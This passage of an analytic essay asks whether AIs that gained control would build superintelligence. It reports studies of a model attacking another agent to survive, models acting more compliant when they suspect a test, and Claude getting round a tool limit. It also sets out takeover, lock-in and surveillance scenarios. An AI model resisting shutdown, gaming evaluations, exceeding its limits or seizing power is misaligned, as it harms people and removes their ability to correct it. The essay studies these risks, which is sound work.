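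Other behaviour is harder to explain as persistence. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog found that models in simulations went against a user's instructions for reasons of their own, such as protecting another model or influencing an evaluation. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), two agents shared a simulated world that was running out of energy. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83 per cent of trials, but in only 17 per cent when the instructions described the situation as a game. Four other models, including the newer GPT-4.1, never attacked. The percentages are consistent with only six trials per model, so they show that such behaviour is possible but are weak evidence of how common it is.

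### Do models try to improve themselves?

A direct test would be to give a capable model the means to retrain itself or build a successor, assign it an unrelated job, and see what it does. There seems to be no published test like this. Evaluations such as METR's measure how well models can do AI research, not whether they would choose to do it.

Two small studies come closest to testing this. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) ran agents 18 times without giving them a task. No agent asked for greater abilities or complained about the limits of its tools. This is mildly reassuring, but if agents asked for greater abilities in 15 per cent of all such runs, there would still be about a one in 20 chance of seeing no requests in 18 runs, and AIs that ran a government would have far more opportunities to make one.

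In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models tools to rewrite their own system prompts, the instructions that a model reads before every conversation. Each model started with a blank prompt. It could draft a new one, test it in conversations, and then adopt it or declare that it had finished. Stroganov told the models that they had no goal in one set of runs, told them to make themselves happier in another, and told them to make themselves better in a third. Each model had three runs with each instruction, usually with a limit of 20 rewrites.

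| Model | Stopped, no goal | Stopped, told to become happier | Stopped, told to become better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| All models | 15 of 18 | 9 of 18 | 7 of 18 |

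Models were much more likely to stop on their own when nobody had told them to improve. But even with no goal, the models used the tools available to change themselves, writing at least one new prompt in every run.

The two Claude models stopped after testing their prompts and finding nothing that needed fixing. Claude Opus 4.5 discarded 72 per cent of its drafts, compared with 4 per cent for GPT-4o. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to 101 rewrites, and it still hadn't stopped. Its output described each rewrite as a significant improvement, but one typical rewrite mostly replaced adjectives, such as "Enhanced" with "Unbounded". This looks more like the repetition in BioBlue than like ambition. To stop at "good enough", a model has to recognise when a change makes no difference, and GPT-4o apparently couldn't.

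Stroganov also found that certain values, including honesty and curiosity, kept appearing in the prompts even after a hundred rewrites. This is weak evidence against rapid goal drift. But the study measured the prompts' content, not the models' subsequent behaviour, and the models' parameters never changed. Rewriting a prompt also takes little effort and is easy to reverse. The AI systems never faced the central choice in the break-even model, where a large gain in ability comes with a risk of losing the goal.

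### From the test to the seat of power

A model that thinks it is being tested may behave differently. Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned about whether it was in a test and became more compliant when it suspected it was, according to the news site Upstox's summary of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic called the effect moderate and didn't think that it hid important problems. Thinking it is in a test can also make a model less careful. In the four cases that Anthropic described in September, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but Claude was in fact connected. Neither behaviour is a good guide to what a model would do if it knew that its decisions were real and final.

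A model's behavior also depends on its opportunities. A present model may never try to build a chip factory because it lacks that goal, or because it predicts that it would fail. Tests can't easily distinguish these explanations while models lack the means to build one. The Claude models got around a limit on a tool when they had a way to do so, and AIs in control would be able to do far more.

Researchers also have no established way to tell which goal lies behind a model's behaviour, according to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), which argues for examining a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. It tested this approach on an agent crossing a simple grid. The agent's internal activity contained a rough map of its own position and the goal's, and its moves broadly fitted that map. Locating a goal on a grid is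 much simpler than finding out whether an AI wants one painted fence or as many as possible.

People can still step in when a test goes badly. Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations after the incidents it reported in October. If AIs were in control, they would decide whether to restrict themselves in this way.

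## Could superintelligence be built even if most AIs in control did not want it?

The AIs in control would be those that had seized or received power, so they would not be a random sample of all AIs. How they gained power is evidence about what they want.

### What a takeover would reveal

A failed takeover would probably end with people shutting the AI down or retraining it, so an AI needs a strong reason to try. Suppose 80 per cent of the AIs able to attempt a takeover have modest goals and 20 per cent have open-ended ones. Suppose also that one in 100 of the modest AIs would try, compared with one in five of the ambitious ones, and that both kinds are equally likely to succeed. If an AI then takes over, the chance that its goals are modest is

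(0.8 × 0.01) / (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 17 per cent

Most AIs in this example have modest goals, but the one in power probably has more ambitious ones. Paying AIs to cooperate would make that even more likely, because the payments would mainly deter AIs with modest goals from taking power.

| How AIs came to power | Modest AIs that would try | Ambitious AIs that would try | Chance that the AI in control is modest |
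|---|---|---|---|
| Risky takeover, with payments for cooperating | 0.1% | 20% | 2% |
| Risky takeover, no payments | 1% | 20% | 17% |
| Takeover when people threaten the AIs' goals | 10% | 20% | 67% |
| Easy takeover | 60% | 100% | 71% |
| People hand over power | – | – | 80% |

These percentages are invented, but they illustrate when a takeover would be weak evidence of ambition. If people planned to knock down the fence, the fence painter would have little to lose by resisting them, and might seize the country just to protect the fence. An AI that already ran the police and the power grid might be able to take over with almost no risk, so even a small benefit could be reason enough.

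An ambitious AI might also look modest for a while after taking over. In the online post *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving*, KvmanThinking (2025) argued that an AI would need to be very capable to improve itself without changing its values, and that an AI that capable could already take over. Another user, Josh Snider, also expected AIs to be able to take over before they could build a more powerful AI that perfectly shared their values. If so, an ambitious AI could spend years in power at roughly human level while it worked on the alignment problem. People couldn't conclude from this delay that it would never upgrade itself.

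### Power that no AI seized

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how AIs could gain control without any of them trying to. Economies and governments now serve people fairly well, partly because they need people to function. In the United States, workers receive about 60 per cent of GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Once AI does most jobs better and more cheaply than people, companies that insist on human oversight will lose business to companies that don't. Governments funded by taxes on AI profits will depend less on their citizens. Companies can then use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, which makes the process harder to stop.

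AIs that gained power this way would have done so by being useful, so having power would not be evidence that they were ambitious. This route to AI control seems more likely than any other to put AIs with modest goals in charge.

The competition that put these AIs in control might continue. A company that replaced its managers with AIs to keep up with its rivals would have the same reason to replace those AIs with better ones. Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy that eventually directs almost all its activity towards AI operations, such as building vast computing infrastructure. No AI would have to want this, as long as the companies that built the most infrastructure outgrew the others.

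*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume, openly or not, that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. These accounts therefore can't be used as evidence that progress would continue once AIs were in charge. It might well continue if thousands of AI-run companies were still competing, but a single AI government with no rivals would not face that competitive pressure.

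### Work that nobody has to want

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler argued that AI could become superintelligent without any AI wanting to improve itself. AI research consists of loosely connected tasks, such as designing chips, inventing training algorithms and writing tests, and none of them requires an AI that can do everything. If AI can speed up every task that people do, it can speed up all of these, so research could advance extremely fast even if each AI did one limited job on a fixed budget and then stopped.

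Drexler uses translation as his example of a limited job. A translation system might contain more knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology than any person has, but acquiring power would only divert it from translating. Developing a better translation system is also a finite job. Drexler concluded that AIs that transform themselves have "no natural role" in AI research, although it could produce them.

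Drexler meant this to be reassuring, because it implied that people could have very capable AI without building an ambitious agent. It is less reassuring if people are counting on AIs' modest goals to prevent superintelligence. The outcome depends on who assigns the tasks, as with the short-sighted AIs on a ten-year project. Drexler thought it natural that organisations or AI agents using such services would pursue power and resources.

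He also expected human leaders to keep making strategic decisions themselves, because speed matters less in strategy and people can evaluate an AI's advice before acting on it. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to force leaders to hand over many of those decisions. If they are right, the AIs assigning the tasks may be following inherited instructions. An AI told to keep its company ahead of its rivals might order research into better AI every year without wanting to become more capable itself.

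AI companies already work partly as Drexler described. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude led or collaborated with people in more than 90 per cent of the work, but it wasn't fully autonomous in any part that Anthropic measured. About 30,000 AI agents were running on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

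The motive for this work comes from the company. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* describes an investor filing in which Anthropic said that each version of Claude helps build the next and that this strengthens the company's lead over competitors. The Decoder reports that, after a fairly vague request, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its own carried out later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna. Sol didn't need to want a more capable Luna for its own sake, because OpenAI had asked for one.

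Current models can't yet do all of AI research themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. The models' best attempts achieved only 15 per cent of the human method's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments.

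Another test gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main research questions of two unpublished AI papers. The papers' original authors rejected both attempts. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within a day. They finished hours early with more than half of one budget unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it. Agents that give up this easily won't build a superintelligence alone, but they can still do most of the work if someone else supplies the judgement and persistence.

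AI help with research already seems to matter a good deal. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that by October 2026 the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. Anthropic removed most of the strongest evidence from the published version. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, mostly as an assistant. AIs able to run human affairs would presumably be much better researchers than today's models, so lack of skill probably wouldn't stop them from building superintelligence.

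### One AI in a hundred

AIs in control could stop assigning research toward superintelligence, but that might prevent it only if all of them stopped. In a comment on KvmanThinking's post, faul_sname imagined 100 AI agents, 99 of which refuse to build a more capable successor because they expect that it won't advance their goals. The remaining agent builds it, either because it doesn't care whether the successor advances its goals or because it wrongly believes the successor will share them.

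If each of 100 AIs has a 99 per cent chance of not building superintelligence, and their decisions are independent, the chance that none of them builds it is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. With more AIs, each would have to be more reliable to keep the chance that high.

| Chance that each AI holds back | All of 100 hold back | All of 1,000 hold back | All of 30,000 hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | Almost never |
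| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | Almost never |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 5% |
| 99.9999% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 97% |

KvmanThinking replied that any AI with goals would care whether its successor shared them. But faul_sname was thinking of present-day agents, which use tools repeatedly until they complete a task. An agent told to speed up code for AI chips will rewrite the code and test it. It is very unlikely to consider whether the code will help to train a future competitor, and if it doesn't, concern about a successor's goals can't stop it from helping to build one.

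However, the decisions of 100 AIs probably wouldn't be independent. If all of them were copies of one model in similar situations, they would tend to decide alike, and the chance that they all held back would be close to 99 per cent. With five different models and 20 copies of each, it would be about 95 per cent. These figures are optimistic, because copies can still behave differently if they have different instructions or memories. Similarity also has a drawback, because if one copy were persuaded by a mistaken argument for building a successor, the other 99 probably would be too.

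The lone dissenter also needs resources. An AI with 1 per cent of the world's computing power might take decades to do what all the AIs together could do in a year, and the others might notice. But if it kept making minor improvements and its resources grew 10 per cent a year faster than everyone else's combined, it would go from 1 per cent to half of the total in about 48 years. If they grew 50 per cent a year faster, it would take about 11 years. In the same discussion, faul_sname suggested that AIs that don't care about keeping their values might outcompete those that do.

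A dissenter could also give the other AIs a reason to build a superintelligence themselves. Suppose a rival is about to become superintelligent, which would cut the fence painter's chance of success from 99.9 to 50 per cent. If upgrading itself would raise that chance to 90 per cent, the painter should accept a drift risk of up to 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 44 per cent, even though its goal is as modest as before.

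### Forbidding everyone else

A superintelligence built by people, a dissenting AI or another country could take away whatever the AIs in control had, so they have a reason to prevent any rival from building one. A single AI in control, or a coalition whose members trusted each other, could forbid the research and seize the chips of anyone who continued it.

Some AIs with modest goals would not enforce a ban on superintelligence. An AI that cares only about today would not fund inspections to stop a project that will take ten years. An AI that only wants to paint the fence once has nothing left to protect after it finishes. The AIs with the best reason to enforce a ban are those that want something to last, such as the guardian of the red car. But those AIs might eventually build a superintelligence themselves if they thought it would guard the car better than they could, and they would then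 want the ban to apply only to others.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) is the most detailed study of how well such a regime could defend itself. It considers a "dominant institution" with overwhelming military and economic power and as many loyal AIs as it needs. These AIs are only about as intelligent as people, but they can do every essential job, so the institution doesn't depend on the cooperation of anyone disloyal. It can also watch anyone who might build weapons, a rival institution or a spacecraft to escape its control.

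In the most extreme version, a separate AI watches each person all the time. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times world economic output at the time. The price of computing has historically fallen between sixfold and 300-fold per decade. Two more decades at those rates would reduce the cost to between $8 billion and $19 trillion a year. A regime that halted all technological progress immediately would miss these savings, so it might want better chips before it imposed a complete freeze.

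Far less surveillance might be enough, because training the largest present models takes huge data centres, which are hard to hide. But Genewein and colleagues estimated that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for the same result to about a third each year. If that continued for ten years, a project that once needed 59,000 chips could run on one. A ban would therefore have to cover research into algorithms as well as large data centres, and a few people with ordinary computers can do some of that research.

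### Would the police have to be superintelligent?

A ban on superintelligence would defeat its own purpose if enforcing it required a superintelligence. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that a loyal AI may not understand what a much more capable AI is doing, even while watching it. The institution enforcing the ban might therefore have to stay at the forefront of AI technology, possibly by prohibiting anything better than its own.

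A ban avoids the problem if it starts early and has no gaps. As long as nobody has a more capable AI, the inspectors only have to catch people and AIs of about their own ability, whom they can greatly outnumber. But if a secret project gets well ahead, the regime might need a more capable AI to find or defeat it. It would then face the same choice as the fence painter with the dangerous rival, so a ban can hold AI at human level only while it works nearly perfectly.

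Finnveden and colleagues suggest how the institution could build slightly stronger AIs if it had to. Several of its existing AIs, with more combined processing power than the new AI, would check each decision the new AI made. This seems safer than a single large upgrade, but an institution that did this whenever it felt threatened might reach superintelligence in small steps.

A regime that used eight billion human-level AIs as inspectors to prevent superintelligence might itself become a collective superintelligence if the AIs shared information and worked together.

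### How long it could last

Finnveden and colleagues think that a dominant institution could keep its goals for millions of years and plausibly for trillions. They argue that this is feasible but don't claim it is likely. They also assume that the institution has solved the alignment problem for human-level AIs, and they leave aside whether a stable institution could arise after misaligned AIs take over. Such AIs would, however, have the advantage of not needing to design a new mind with the right goals, because an exact copy of an AI starts with the same goals as the original.

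The institution could protect its goals from accidental damage by storing several copies of them. If each of three copies has an independent 1 per cent chance of an error in the same place, the chance that a majority is wrong is about 0.03 per cent. With five copies it is about 0.001 per cent. Storing the copies far apart makes it less likely that a single fire or earthquake would destroy them all.

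This doesn't stop an AI's goals from changing as it learns. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting AIs often to a version that the institution has thoroughly tested. For an important decision, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original AI, explain the situation to each in a different order, and compare their answers. If an idea reliably changed the AIs' values, the institution could forbid them to think about it. It could even end progress in philosophy and technology, so that its AIs would have little new to learn.

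Ending technological progress would suit AIs that never wanted superintelligence, but the halt couldn't last forever. The Sun will probably make the Earth uninhabitable for plants and animals within one or two billion years, and AIs that wanted to protect something for longer would have to move it. However, they could put off the necessary research for hundreds of millions of years.

The ban has to hold every year, because a single failure could let a superintelligence be built. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the yearly risk of failure would have to be below about one in 1.4 million. That seems impossible for any human government, but Finnveden and colleagues point out that an AI regime would avoid many of the usual causes of failure. Human regimes often change course when a leader dies, collapse when soldiers stop obeying orders, or lose a war with a foreign power. AIs don't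 age, the soldiers would be loyal AIs, and a world government would have no foreign powers to fight. The regime also wouldn't have to be this reliable at first. It could make itself secure for a few decades and use that time to become secure for a few centuries.

People might then be unable to remove AI rulers, even ones no cleverer than people. The rulers would make mistakes, but after each one they could correct every copy of themselves. Strikes would achieve nothing if AIs did all the essential work. The surveillance that stopped people from building a superintelligence would also help stop them from organising a revolt.

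Such a regime would not have to be cruel. Finnveden and colleagues note that it could let people change its policies by voting and still be impossible to overthrow, and that killing people would go far beyond what stability requires. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which people grow richer but lose any say in the economy's direction, and a worse one in which AIs outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. The outcome for people would depend largely on what goals the AIs had when the regime made those goals permanent. An AI that wanted only to keep an electricity grid running might maintain it for a million years, whether or not anyone still used it.
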